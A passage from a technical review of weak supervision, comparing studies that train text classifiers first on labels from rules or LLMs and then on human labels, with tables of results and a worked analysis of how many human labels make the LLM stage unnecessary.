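| BlueBERT, with paraphrases | 0.770 | 0.798 | 0.028 |

The paraphrases hardly changed the gain, but using BlueBERT, a medical encoder, more than halved it. BlueBERT had already learned some of what the first stage would have taught it. But medical pretraining did not reliably replace the first stage. With human labels only and no paraphrases, BlueBERT scored 0.741, below the 0.775 that plain BERT reached with the recipe. Two other biomedical encoders, BioBERT and Clinical BioBERT, scored 0.616 and 0.677, below plain BERT. Smit and colleagues suspect this was due to differences in vocabulary and training settings.

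CheXbert also had little room to improve. When Smit and colleagues scored a radiologist against another radiologist's labels, the result was 0.805, only 0.007 above CheXbert.

### Three, ten or fifty hospital notes

Hsu and Roberts used an LLM as the teacher and far fewer human labels. The student was PubMedBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text. Their phrase-marking tasks come from three public collections of hospital notes, with 190, 790 and 303 training notes respectively. In the first, the student marks clinical events, such as tests and treatments, and expressions of time. In the second, it marks the personal details that a hospital must remove before sharing notes, and in the third, drugs and their properties.

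Three notes contain many labels, because a typical note has 82 marked phrases in the collection with events and times, 147 in the drug collection and 18 in the collection with personal details.

In the main version of the experiment, Hsu and Roberts also tuned the teacher, Llama2-13B, on the human-labelled notes before it labelled the rest. The table shows F1 with three human-labelled notes.

| Task | Human-only training | Tuned Llama2-13B used directly | Recipe with tuned teacher |
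|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical events | 0.595 | 0.742 | 0.777 |
| Time expressions | 0.275 | 0.605 | 0.754 |
| Personal details | 0.308 | 0.590 | 0.634 |
| Drugs and their properties | 0.656 | 0.625 | 0.775 |

The recipe beat human-only training by 12 to 48 points and beat the tuned LLM on every task. But this version uses the human labels twice, once to improve the teacher and once in the second stage, so the gains in the table are larger than weak labels from an ordinary LLM would give.

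The simpler version, with an untuned Llama2-13B, is the fairer test. It beat human-only training by up to 17.1 points on events, 3.5 to 27.5 points on personal details, and 1.1 to 8.8 points on drugs, depending on the number of human-labelled notes. With three notes, the tuned version gained 18.1, 32.5 and 11.9 points on the same tasks, so most of the benefit remains without tuning. On time expressions with fewer than ten notes, the untuned version did about as well as the tuned Llama used directly, which implies an F1 of roughly 0.6 with three notes, more than twice the human-only score.

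Tuning helped partly because the untuned teacher missed many phrases. In the collection with events and times, the untuned Llama marked 9,804 phrases, while people marked 17,933. After tuning on three notes, Llama marked 20,402.

The advantage shrank quickly as people labelled more notes. With ten notes, the main version beat human-only training by 4.7 to 16.8 points. With fifty, it scored 1.3 points below human-only training on time expressions, the only clear loss in the study. Hsu and Roberts think that fifty notes were enough to teach the student this task correctly, so the weak labels, with their errors, did more harm than good. That is plausible, but a difference of 1.3 points on one task could also be due to chance. With fifty human-labelled notes, the recipe still scored 2.2 to 6.1 points below a student trained on human labels for every note in the training set. The version published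 in *Scientific Reports* in March 2025 has the same main figures.

The same decline appears when the first stage teaches a broader skill than the final task. In *NuNER*, Bogdanov, Constantin and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to mark every entity it could find in web text and invent a type for each, such as "NFL player" or "NFL team". This produced a million sentences with 4.38 million marked entities of 200,000 types. They trained RoBERTa on these labels, then on human labels for four tasks covering general text, biology, restaurants and films. For comparison, they trained ordinary RoBERTa on only the human labels.

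| Human-labelled examples per entity type | RoBERTa without the first stage (F1) | RoBERTa with the first stage (F1) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 24.5 | 39.4 | 14.9 |
| 4 to 8 | 44.7 | 59.6 | 15.0 |
| 16 to 32 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 9.7 |
| 64 to 128 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 6.1 |

These gains are probably larger than a developer would normally see. In this experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the head on the human labels. Ordinary RoBERTa therefore could not adapt its representation of the text to the task, while the other model had already done so on GPT-3.5's labels.

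A first stage on 1,000 LLM-labelled sentences gave more than half the gain of one on a million. With 8 to 16 human-labelled examples per type, ordinary RoBERTa scored 52.6. A first stage on 1,000 sentences raised this to 60.3, and one on a million raised it to 64.8.

### Rare classes in a larger human-labelled set

A set of several hundred human-labelled reports can contain very few examples of some classes. Datta and Roberts (2023), in *Weakly supervised spatial relation extraction from radiology reports*, trained a student to identify how the parts of a radiologist's sentence relate. In "hazy opacity of the lung consistent with hyaline membrane disease", for example, the opacity is the finding, the lung is its location, "consistent with" is a hedge, and the disease is a possible diagnosis. There are nine such roles.

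The weak labels came from 19 hand-written rules, which Datta and Roberts combined with Snorkel and applied to as many as 50,000 reports. The student was a large BERT model that had already been pretrained on hospital notes. In the second stage, it trained on about 290 human-labelled reports. The F1 scores are averages over ten splits of the data into training and test reports.

The student scored 52.5 overall after training only on LLM-generated labels, compared with 66.3 for training only on human labels and 68.8 for the full recipe. LLM-generated labels can therefore improve the final classifier even when a student trained on them alone is much worse than one trained on the human labels.

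Most of the improvement was on the less common roles.

| Role in the sentence | Number of human-labelled examples | Human-only F1 | Recipe F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1,537 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Finding | 1,491 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Relative position | 398 | 66.3 | 65.0 |
| Hedge | 249 | 57.8 | 64.0 |
| Diagnosis | 190 | 50.8 | 56.5 |
| Position of a device | 167 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| Distance | 45 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
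| Cause of a finding | 33 | 0 | 45.2 |
| Associated process | 21 | 0 | 50.0 |

Distances are rare but easy to recognise because they contain a number and a unit, so human labels alone were enough to learn them. The last row is odd because the student still scored zero on associated processes after the first stage, so it had not learned to recognise them from the weak labels. It may have learned something more general, such as how to find the phrases that fill a role, and then needed only a few human examples for the new one. But with 21 examples spread over ten splits, the 50.0 is very rough.

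The comparison gives the recipe a slight advantage. Datta and Roberts took the human-only scores from their earlier work, which used the same ten splits. For the new work, a physician labelled 60 more reports, which Datta and Roberts used to write the rules and choose the training settings. The human-only student did not train on those reports, which would have enlarged its training set by about a fifth.

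This study gives little evidence that weak labels can do harm when human labels are plentiful, though Hsu and Roberts cite it for that. In a separate test on 35 reports, the recipe's F1 fell from 63.6 with 75% of the human-labelled training reports to 63.0 with all of them. The drop is too small to mean much on so few reports, and the test didn't include a student trained only on human labels for comparison.

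### Stronger students gain less

Csanády and colleagues tested the recipe on two tasks with several kinds of student model. On IMDb, the students trained first on 50,000 film reviews that Llama-2-70B had labelled positive or negative, then on 25,000 reviews with reference labels. The other task was to decide whether a medical term relates to the human nervous system. For this, the students trained first on 10,000 terms labelled by Llama, then on 1,000 labelled by humans. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column gives the share of the human-only student's errors that the recipe removed.

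| Student | Human-only | Recipe | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | | |
| DistilBERT | 91.23 | 92.53 | 1.30 | 15% |
| BERT-base | 92.35 | 93.47 | 1.12 | 15% |
| BERT-large | 94.29 | 95.03 | 0.74 | 13% |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.74 | 95.23 | 0.49 | 9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 96.54 | 96.68 | 0.14 | 4% |
| **Medical terms** | | | | |
| BERT-large | 94.84 | 96.14 | 1.30 | 25% |
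| RoBERTa-large | 95.00 | 96.64 | 1.64 | 33% |
| BiomedBERT-large | 96.72 | 96.92 | 0.20 | 6% |

A more accurate student has fewer errors left to correct, so it is bound to gain less from the recipe. But the recipe also removes a smaller share of those errors. On the film reviews, it removed 15% of DistilBERT's errors and 4% of RoBERTa-large's. A student's accuracy without the recipe matters more than its size. RoBERTa-base is much smaller than BERT-large, yet it was more accurate after human-only training and gained less from the recipe.

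RoBERTa-large gained almost nothing on film reviews but more than any other student on medical terms. One obvious difference is that the film reviews had 25,000 human labels and the medical terms had 1,000. BiomedBERT-large, which was pretrained on biomedical text, did slightly better with only those 1,000 labels than RoBERTa-large did with the whole recipe. Csanády and colleagues therefore suggest the recipe as an alternative to building an encoder for a specialised field. Based on their figures, an existing specialised encoder seems worth trying first, since it requires no LLM labels.

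The smallest gains in the table are hard to distinguish from zero. The 0.14-point gain on film reviews is 35 reviews out of 25,000. The reference labels may also be too unreliable to show whether these students are still improving. When people re-judged 100 of the final RoBERTa-large's supposed errors, they agreed with the model on 39 and with the reference on 32.

On the 1,000 medical test terms, BiomedBERT-large gains 0.20 points, or two terms, and the ranges over five training runs overlap. RoBERTa-large gains 1.64 points, or about 16 terms, and the ranges are far apart. These ranges reflect only differences between training runs, and another sample of 1,000 test terms could give a somewhat different gain.

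### When the weak labels add something

The first stage helps if it teaches the encoder something it had not already learned and that the human labels are too few to teach. You can roughly predict this by comparing a student trained only on human labels with the LLM teacher.

On three tasks, students that scored below the labeler after human-only training gained more from its labels than students that scored above it. Llama-2-70B classified 95.4% of the IMDb test reviews correctly. The four students below that level gained between 0.49 and 1.30 points, while RoBERTa-large, which was above it, gained 0.14. On medical terms, Llama was 96.5% accurate. The two students below that level gained 1.30 and 1.64 points, and BiomedBERT-large, just above it, gained 0.20. On X-rays, the rules scored 0.743. The BERT students that started below this gained about 0.07, and BlueBERT with paraphrases, which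 scored 0.770 without the rules' labels, gained 0.028.

A larger student, an encoder trained on text from the right field, and more human labels each reduce the gain from training on LLM labels first, because they bring the score from human labels alone closer to the teacher's. The effect of each also depends on the others. Hsu and Roberts used a biomedical encoder and still gained a great deal, because three human-labelled notes are too few even for an encoder already trained on biomedical text.

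The comparison with the teacher is only a guide, because it averages over all classes. In Datta and Roberts's study, the recipe added 2.5 points even though the weakly trained student was 14 points worse overall than the human-only one. The weakly trained student had an F1 of about 31 on the causes of findings, while the human-only student never identified one correctly. A teacher that is worse on average can still help with the classes that have the fewest human-labelled examples.

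### Labels or extra text?

The first stage also exposes the student to much more text from the task's domain. In the IMDb experiment, for instance, the recipe's students trained on 50,000 more film reviews than the human-only students. Some of the gain might come from the extra text and not from Llama's labels. A developer could get this benefit without an LLM by continuing the encoder's self-supervised pretraining on the unlabelled reviews.

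Two experiments suggest that the labels matter as well. The recipe still helped when Datta and Roberts used an encoder already pretrained for 300,000 steps on notes from MIMIC-III, the database that their reports came from. Bogdanov and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 50,000 Wikipedia sentences, once with entity labels derived from the links between articles and once with GPT-3.5's labels. After further training on one or two human-labeled examples per type, the first model scored 32.5 and the second 38.2. Both sets of text came from the same source, so the better score must be due to the labels.

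A direct test would use self-supervised learning to pretrain the human-only student on the same unlabelled text, then compare it with the recipe. Csanády and colleagues came close with BiomedBERT-large, though its developers had pretrained it on far more biomedical text than the 10,000 terms that Llama labelled. On that task, BiomedBERT-large with human labels alone did about as well as a general encoder with the recipe. On X-ray reports, plain BERT with the recipe did better than BlueBERT with human labels alone.

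### Would a better teacher change the answer?

These experiments used hand-written rules, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as teachers, all much weaker than the best LLMs of 2026. A more accurate teacher should increase the recipe's advantage, because the score from training on human labels alone doesn't depend on the teacher. The advantage should also persist at larger numbers of human labels.

Hsu and Roberts tested this on the drug task by replacing Llama2-13B with the newer and larger Llama-3-70B, without tuning either model. The resulting students scored 1.1 to 6.1 points higher, but still lower than the students of Llama2-13B after Hsu and Roberts had tuned it on the human-labelled notes.

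A more capable LLM is not always a better labeller. GPT-4 labelled 94.6% of the medical terms correctly and Llama-2-70B 96.5%, with a prompt that Csanády and colleagues wrote for this task. The instructions excluded blood vessels, even when they connect to the nervous system, and a more capable LLM will not necessarily draw such a boundary where people would.

*CliniCIRCA* (2026) compares training on LLM labels with training on human labels for mental health records, but does not train on them in sequence. Models trained on LLM labels beat models trained on the smaller human-labelled set in all three tasks and with all five models tested. On one task, Mistral-24B scored 0.847 with LLM labels and 0.715 with human labels, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.795 and 0.606. The trained models are themselves LLMs and the human-labelled set was small, so this is mainly further evidence that LLM labels are useful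 when there are few human labels.

Kurniawan and colleagues had about 1,500 human-labelled tweets for training and found much less benefit. Students trained on a mix of weak and human labels did better than those trained on weak labels alone, but rarely better than those trained on human labels alone. This does not test the recipe directly, because the weak labels in the mix could pull the student towards the teacher's mistakes until the end of training.

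## Should scarce human labels be used to tune the first stage or to train?

A developer with a few hundred human labels can train on them in the second stage or hold them back as a validation set, which is used to compare versions of the student, choose training settings and decide when to stop. For CheXbert, Smit and colleagues split their labelled reports, using 750 for training and 250 to pick the best version.

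Many methods for learning from weak labels train only on those labels, but their developers often tune them on validation sets with thousands of human labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the human labels would be more useful as training examples. On most tasks they were, once there were ten or twenty per class.

### Five ways to learn from weak labels

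Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets. Four are for sorting texts: news articles by topic (AGNews), film reviews (IMDb) and business reviews (Yelp) by sentiment, and questions by the kind of answer they call for (TREC). Two are for naming the relation between two things in a sentence, with SemEval covering general text and ChemProt covering chemicals and proteins. CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes are for marking names.

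The weak labels came mostly from hand-written rules. For film reviews, words such as "beautiful" and "talented" count as positive votes, the phrase "than the movie" counts as a negative vote, and the review gets the label with the most votes. On the six classification datasets, the rules labelled between 55% (ChemProt) and 81% (AGNews) of the test texts correctly.

Zhu and colleagues always used RoBERTa-base as the student and ran each experiment five times. They compared five ways of training the student on the weak labels.

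| Method | What it does about wrong labels | Can it run without human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Nothing; it treats every weak label as correct | Yes |
| L2R | Gives each weakly labelled text a weight, and adjusts the weights so that the student does better on the validation set | No |
| MLC | Trains a second network to correct the weak labels, again guided by the validation set | No |
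| BOND | Stops training early, then retrains the student on its own confident predictions | Yes |
| COSINE | Also retrains on confident predictions, and pulls texts with the same predicted class towards similar representations | Yes |

More elaborate methods have more settings to tune. Zhu and colleagues searched ranges that give nine combinations of settings for plain training and 216 for COSINE, which also has a confidence threshold, a regularisation strength and a schedule for updating its predictions.

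### Tuning without human labels

Zhu and colleagues first tested whether the methods still worked without human validation labels. They ran each method in three ways: tuned on human labels, tuned on the rules' labels for the same validation texts, and untuned, with five random combinations of settings. They then compared each student with the rules applied directly to the test texts, using the relative gain (P − P_w)/P_w, where P is the student's score and P_w is the rules' score. The rules were 73.9% accurate on film reviews, so a student with 81.2% accuracy would have a relative gain of about 10%.

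All five methods beat the rules when Zhu and colleagues tuned them on human labels, and COSINE and L2R did best. When the methods were tuned on the rules' labels, they barely beat the rules and did no better than with random settings. A model scores better on a validation set labelled by the teacher when it copies the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues call a method useful only if its student beats the weak labels. That standard is reasonable when the weak labels come from rules, which take almost no compute to run on new texts. It is too strict for LLM labels, because a student that only matches its teacher can still be worth using if it runs hundreds of times faster.

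### Using the same labels for training

Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base only on the full validation sets, which contain between 178 and about 12,000 human-labelled texts. They kept the settings fixed, including the 6,000 training steps, so they needed no further labels for tuning. In all but one case, this model beat six weak-supervision methods that had used the same human labels for tuning.

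Thousands of labels are a lot to use for tuning, so Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 5 to 50 labels per class, or 50 to 500 sentences for marking names. In unbalanced datasets, they drew the texts at random, so the per-class numbers are averages and a rare class could have fewer labels.

A few validation labels were usually enough for the weakly supervised students to outperform the rules. The benefit of more labels levelled off at around 30 per class or 200 sentences, though on film reviews most methods kept improving. More labels probably help because a small validation set measures accuracy only roughly. If a student is 85% accurate, its score on 50 texts has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing two versions on the same texts is somewhat more precise because they share many of their errors. Even so, 50 labels are enough to detect a training run that has gone badly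 wrong, but rarely enough to tell apart two settings whose accuracy differs by a point.

Training on the human labels became better than tuning with them after relatively few labels. COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods, beat training on human labels alone when there were fewer than five per class. With ten per class, human-only training beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets. On the two relation datasets, it needed between ten and twenty per class. In named entity recognition, it needed 50 sentences on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes, which has 18 entity types. Those 400 sentences are about 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE trained on.

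These figures make human-only training look slightly better than it is. Zhu and colleagues trained on the human labels in four ways, three of which update only a small part of the model, and the counts above come from whichever way overtook COSINE first. On three text-sorting datasets, that was LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, with ten labels per class. On news topics, LoRA was still about one point behind COSINE with 20 labels per class, although another method, adapters, was ahead. A developer with so few labels could not have known in advance which method to use.

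### Tuning first, then training

The developer can use the same human labels for both tuning and training. Zhu and colleagues also tuned the first stage on the human labels and then continued training the same student on them for 6,000 steps. They did this separately for first stages that used plain training, L2R and COSINE.

Plain training gained the most from the second stage, after which it matched or beat L2R and COSINE on every task, even with five human labels per class. L2R gained little and lost accuracy on Yelp and OntoNotes, perhaps because it had already used the human labels to set its weights. L2R and COSINE also take longer. On the news dataset, the first stage took 0.2 hours with plain training, 0.6 with COSINE and 2.0 with L2R.

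The advantage of these two-stage methods over human-only training shrank as the number of human labels grew. With 50 labels per class, or 500 sentences in the task of marking names, the best of them led by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the six classification datasets, using the human labels only to decide when to stop the first stage. The table shows accuracy in percent when the human labels were used only for training, only for tuning, or for both in turn.

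| Dataset | 5 per class: train | 5 per class: tune | 5 per class: both | 50 per class: train | 50 per class: tune | 50 per class: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Business reviews | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| Film reviews | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Questions | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
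| Relations in general text | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |
| Chemicals and proteins | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

With five labels per class, tuning beat training on all six datasets, by 6 to 19 points, but with 50, training beat tuning on all six, by 2 to 23 points. Doing both was best, or within half a point of the best, in ten of the twelve comparisons. The dataset of relations in general text has only 178 validation labels, so its last three columns are based on about 20 per class.

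The two exceptions are news topics and film reviews with five labels per class, where the second stage lowered accuracy by 4.3 and 2.5 points. The student had only 20 human labels for news topics and 10 for film reviews. In the original experiment, accuracy on these datasets stayed level, and the film-review results varied a lot between runs, so the drops may be partly due to chance. But if a developer has only 20 human labels and a decent teacher, training on those labels may not help.

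With 50 labels per class, two-stage training did better in the repeat than in the original. Training on weak labels and then on human labels beat human-only training by 2 to 6 points on three datasets and trailed it by less than half a point on the other three. Zhang and colleagues also argue that these benchmarks are too easy, with few classes and often carelessly written rules. They found that weak labels stayed useful for much longer on harder tasks.

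### Why the second stage corrects the first

Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments to find out why such a simple sequence works. In one, they varied the encoder, training the ordinary RoBERTa-base and two versions pretrained on only 1 million and 10 million words. During the first stage, they scored each student against both the correct test labels and the labels the rules gave the test texts.

The two versions with little pretraining fitted the rules' labels faster than the correct ones, and had difficulty outperforming the rules at any point in training. The standard RoBERTa-base agreed better with the correct labels early on, then drifted towards the rules' labels. The 10-million-word version has the same architecture as RoBERTa-base, so the difference comes from pretraining, not size. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes an encoder favour general patterns in language over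 superficial ones, such as the keywords the rules use. The early learning described above therefore depends on the encoder having had enough pretraining.

The encoder probably gives less protection against an LLM's mistakes than against a rule's. A rule that counts "than the movie" as criticism makes errors that have little to do with what the review means. But if an LLM labels support for a depressed friend as a disclosure of depression, a well-pretrained encoder can learn that error as a general pattern.

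In the other experiment, Zhu and colleagues held the number of human labels fixed and varied the agreement ratio, which is the share of human-labelled texts whose weak label matches the human one. The student did best at a ratio of about 50% and much worse above about 70%. Even at zero, where every human label contradicted the weak one, results were decent on most datasets, with TREC the exception.

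The drop occurs partly because a higher agreement ratio leaves fewer human labels that correct a weak one. Of 50 human labels, 25 correct a weak label at a ratio of 50%, but only five do at 90%. The best ratio was not zero, though, so human labels that agree with the weak ones must be useful too. They probably keep the student from unlearning what it learned correctly in the first stage.

This matters more for LLMs than for rules. On average, the agreement ratio of a random sample equals the teacher's accuracy. Even the most accurate rules in these experiments, those for news topics, were right only 81% of the time, so 100 randomly chosen human labels would contain about 19 corrections. In the work by Csanády and colleagues, Llama-2-70B labelled 95.4% of the film reviews in the test set correctly, so 100 human labels would contain about five. A teacher that good also leaves less to correct,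 but a developer who wants 50 corrections would need either human labels for about 1,100 random reviews or some way of finding the texts the teacher gets wrong.

### Do the results hold for LLM labels?

Zhu and colleagues did not test LLM labels, and they name the prompted labels of Smith and colleagues as an example of what they left out. One of their arguments against weak labels is also less persuasive for LLMs. They argue that labelling some texts by hand may be quicker and cheaper than writing rules, which takes people who know both the language and how to program. With an LLM, people only need to write and check a prompt. Kurniawan and colleagues paid less than $0.70 in total to choose a teacher from three LLMs and have it label 11,451 tweets.

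Later researchers have tested parts of the argument on LLM labels. Because of Zhu and colleagues' findings, Ye and colleagues used only LLM-labelled validation texts to choose among versions of their student models. On three datasets with labels from Llama-3-70B, plain BERT beat Llama in only one of five experiments, by 0.6 points, and trailed by 0.4 to 6.3 points in the others. This fits the original result. But on SemEval, where the LLMs made far more mistakes, plain BERT beat its teacher in nine of ten experiments, by 2 to 8 points.

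Their own method for repairing labels beat the LLM in 14 of the 15 experiments, so a student can improve on weak labels without a human-labelled validation set. But the method needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues had listed knowing the error rate as a possible exception to their conclusion, since it can replace some tuning. Estimating that rate reliably would normally require some human labels.

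*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) comes closest to repeating the whole comparison. It used GPT-3.5 to mark names in 5,885 sentences of English news. The labels were poor, with an F1 of 54.4 against the corrected human labels. The student was XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, tuned on labels from the same source as its training labels.

| Training labels | F1 on the test set |
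|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 labels | 62.6 |
| GPT-3.5 labels, best of six methods for handling wrong labels | 65.3 |
| GPT-3.5 labels, stopped at the best possible moment | 63.6 |
| GPT-3.5 labels, then a small set of correct labels | 72.1 |
| Only the sentences that GPT-3.5 labelled without error | 75.7 |
| Correct labels for all sentences | 94.0 |

The third row gives an upper limit on what tuning the stopping point can achieve. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored the student on the correct test labels after every pass through the data and kept the best result, which no developer could do in practice. This raised F1 by one point, while training on a small correct set raised it by 9.5 points. The six elaborate methods, which included L2R and BOND, scored between 60.9 and 65.3, and the best score varied widely between runs. This agrees with *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues,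 2022), which found that such methods do not always improve BERT and can make it worse.

Stopping early helps so little because there seems to be no good moment to stop. When Merdjanovska and colleagues added artificial errors to the labels, the student learned the correct pattern first and memorised the errors later. With real errors, it began fitting the wrong labels immediately. They suggest that real errors have their own patterns, which a student can learn.

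This experiment shows that human labels are better used for training than for tuning, but it doesn't show that the GPT-3.5 stage helped, because it has no student trained only on the small correct set. GPT-3.5 is also far behind current LLMs. In the 2026 study by Merdjanovska and colleagues, the best prompt for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b gave labels with an F1 of 85.0 on the same news sentences. A student trained on LLM labels still scored only 84.4, against 94.8 for one trained on correct labels.

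### Counting every human label

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that validation labels should count toward the labeling budget. A method that uses 500 human labels for tuning should be compared with a student trained on those 500 labels. Zhu and colleagues ask researchers to report how they chose their settings, how many human labels a student needs to reach the same score without weak labels, and how the plain two-stage recipe compares. When they trained students only on human labels, they used the same settings for every dataset, so all the human labels went into training.

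Tuning is only one of the ways in which human labels are used. Kurniawan and colleagues trained their LLM-only students without human labels, but chose the teacher using 1,000 human-labelled tweets, two-thirds as many as the 1,497 used to train the human-only students. The 250 texts that Pangakis and Wolken used to improve a prompt should also be counted. Zhang and colleagues fairly gave both sides of their comparison the same validation labels, but for some datasets the people who wrote the rules had also studied 250 labelled examples that the human-only student was not given.

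Test labels can also influence which version of a method is reported. Merdjanovska and colleagues (2026) used no correct labels for training or tuning, but their reported gains from skipping doubtful words come from whichever of six versions scored best on each dataset's test set. Their recommended default version changed F1 by between −0.2 and 1.1 points, or about 0.7 on average.

Shubeli and colleagues tried ten combinations of a first stage and a rule for choosing which posts people should label. With 2,000 human labels, they report a mean AUC of 0.914 for the combination that scored best on each test set. Someone without test labels would have to pick one combination in advance and would probably do slightly worse. They chose the baseline, the best method that uses no human labels, in the same way, so its score is also somewhat too high. They state this, and none of the test labels affected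 training. But a developer making the same choice for a new platform would first have to pay people to label some of its posts.

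## How many human labels make the LLM stage unnecessary?

Training on LLM labels before human labels has a smaller advantage over human-only training as people label more texts. The crossover budget is the number of human labels at which human-only training starts to do better. It depends mainly on how far the LLM labels are from the truth and how much the classifier learns from each human label.

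### An illustration with one unknown number

Suppose the student has to learn only one number. Real classifiers learn millions, so this is only an illustration. The LLM has labelled so many texts that its estimate of the number no longer fluctuates, but its systematic errors shift the estimate from the true value by a fixed bias b. The mean of n human labels is correct on average but varies from sample to sample, with variance v = σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single label.

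The student can combine the two estimates, giving the weak one a weight w and the human one a weight 1 − w. The expected squared error of the combination is

w²b² + (1 − w)²v

The error is smallest when w = v/(b² + v), where it equals b²v/(b² + v). The table uses b = 0.1 and σ = 1, so the weak estimate alone always has an error of 0.01.

| Human labels | Human-only error | Best weight on the weak estimate | Error of the best mixture | Error of a half-and-half mixture |
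|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.00275 |

The best mixture cuts the human-only error by 80% with 25 human labels but by only 9% with 1,000. Its error is σ²/(n + σ²/b²), which is the error of human-only training with σ²/b² extra labels. Here σ²/b² is 100, so the weak labels are equivalent to 100 extra human labels for any n. Those 100 labels matter less as n grows, so the gain shrinks gradually, with no sharp threshold. The LLM stage becomes unnecessary when the gain is too small to justify the work.

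A badly weighted mixture can do worse than human-only training, although the best mixture never does. Giving both estimates equal weight beats human-only training only while n is below 3σ²/b², or 300 labels here. With 1,000 labels, equal weighting nearly triples the error compared with human-only training. In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) likewise found for several statistical models that extra data from a cheaper source can reduce the error considerably, but only with the right weight. Even data unrelated to the real data can help. They trace this to Stein's paradox, which says that when estimating several quantities at once, pulling all the estimates towards an arbitrary fixed point can reduce their total error.

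The right weight depends on the bias b, which a developer does not know. Subtracting the human estimate from the weak one gives an estimate of b, but with 25 human labels that estimate has a standard error of 0.2, twice the bias. With 1,000 labels the standard error is 0.03, but by then the weak estimate should get little weight anyway.

The two-stage recipe never sets w explicitly. The number and size of the training steps in the second stage determine how far the student moves from the weak labels towards the human ones. If the student makes a fixed number of passes over the human labels, more labels mean more steps, so the weak labels lose influence as they become less useful. This is probably one reason the recipe rarely does much worse than training on human labels alone.

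### Splitting a budget

The illustration treats weak labels as free. Mallen and Belrose (2024) gave both kinds of label a price in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* and looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between them. They were interested in supervising AI systems on tasks where a correct label is very expensive, such as deciding whether complex code has a security flaw.

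They turned standard benchmarks into yes-or-no questions and used the benchmarks' correct answers in place of human labels. The teacher was Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels. The student was Llama-3 8B, which is sixteen times as large. In the usual setup, a large LLM teaches a small classifier, and the teacher's mistakes come from a strong model misreading a prompt. Here they come from a weak model that has been trained on many examples.

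The student trained on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. Each stage used a validation set for early stopping, and the labels in that set counted towards the budget. The budget used fictitious prices of $1 for a correct label and 10 cents for a weak one. These prices covered only each additional label, so the budget excluded the 8,000 labels used to train the teacher.

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, the developer cannot afford enough labels of either kind to bring the student close to its best performance, and should buy only weak labels. In the mixed regime, the developer can afford enough weak labels to do this, but not enough correct ones. Additional weak labels eventually teach the student little, so the developer should buy many weak labels and spend the rest of the budget on correct ones. In the quality-dominant regime,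 the developer can afford enough correct labels and should buy only those.

The table shows the best split they found for each budget, averaged over three tasks: choosing story endings, interpreting social situations and answering questions about a passage. Guessing would give 50%. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of labels | Approximate number of labels |
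|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60 ± 3% | all | 170 weak |
| $65 | 70 ± 2% | all | 650 weak |
| $257 | 77 ± 2% | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 correct |
| $1,025 | 82 ± 2% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 correct |
| $4,097 | 87 ± 1% | none | 4,097 correct |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the budget. If 90% of N labels are weak, all N cost 0.9N × $0.10 + 0.1N × $1, or $0.19N, so $257 buys about 1,350 labels. The weak ones cost about $122 and the correct ones $135. At $1,025, the weak labels are 30% of the total but account for about 4% of the cost.

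Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with weak labels at 50 cents instead of 10. At that price, the best use of $1,025 was to buy only correct labels, which brought the student to 80 ± 2%. Weak labels at 10 cents therefore added about two points, which is no more than the variation between runs. With $257, no split at the higher price did better than 63 ± 4%, so a student trained on 257 correct labels alone can't have done better either. With weak labels at 10 cents, the student reached 77% on the same budget, a gain of at least 14 points.

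For this student and these tasks, the first stage helped a lot at about 250 human labels, little at about 1,000, and not at all at about 4,000. The data don't show more precisely where the crossover to human labels alone falls. When Mallen and Belrose averaged over five tasks instead of three, correct labels alone were already best at $1,024. Two variations on their method also reached 82% at $1,025, but with 90% weak labels instead of 30%, so the exact split hardly matters near the crossover. Mallen and Belrose picked each split by its test accuracy, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would do slightly worse.

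The first stage helped partly by teaching the student what the task was. When Mallen and Belrose added two weakly labelled examples to the text of each question, accuracy at $65 rose from 70% to 75%. The prompted student also needed fewer correct labels. It reached 73% with 257 of them and no training on weak labels, although the standard deviation between runs was 10 points. The same prompted student reached 77% when trained on the mixture of weak and correct labels.

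Other studies report different crossover points because they make different comparisons. In text classification, Zhu and colleagues found that training only on human labels overtook a strong method trained only on weak labels at around ten to twenty human labels per class. In hate speech detection, Shubeli and colleagues needed 200 to 800 human labels, added to Llama-3's, to beat the best classifier trained without human labels. Neither figure shows when the LLM's labels stop helping.

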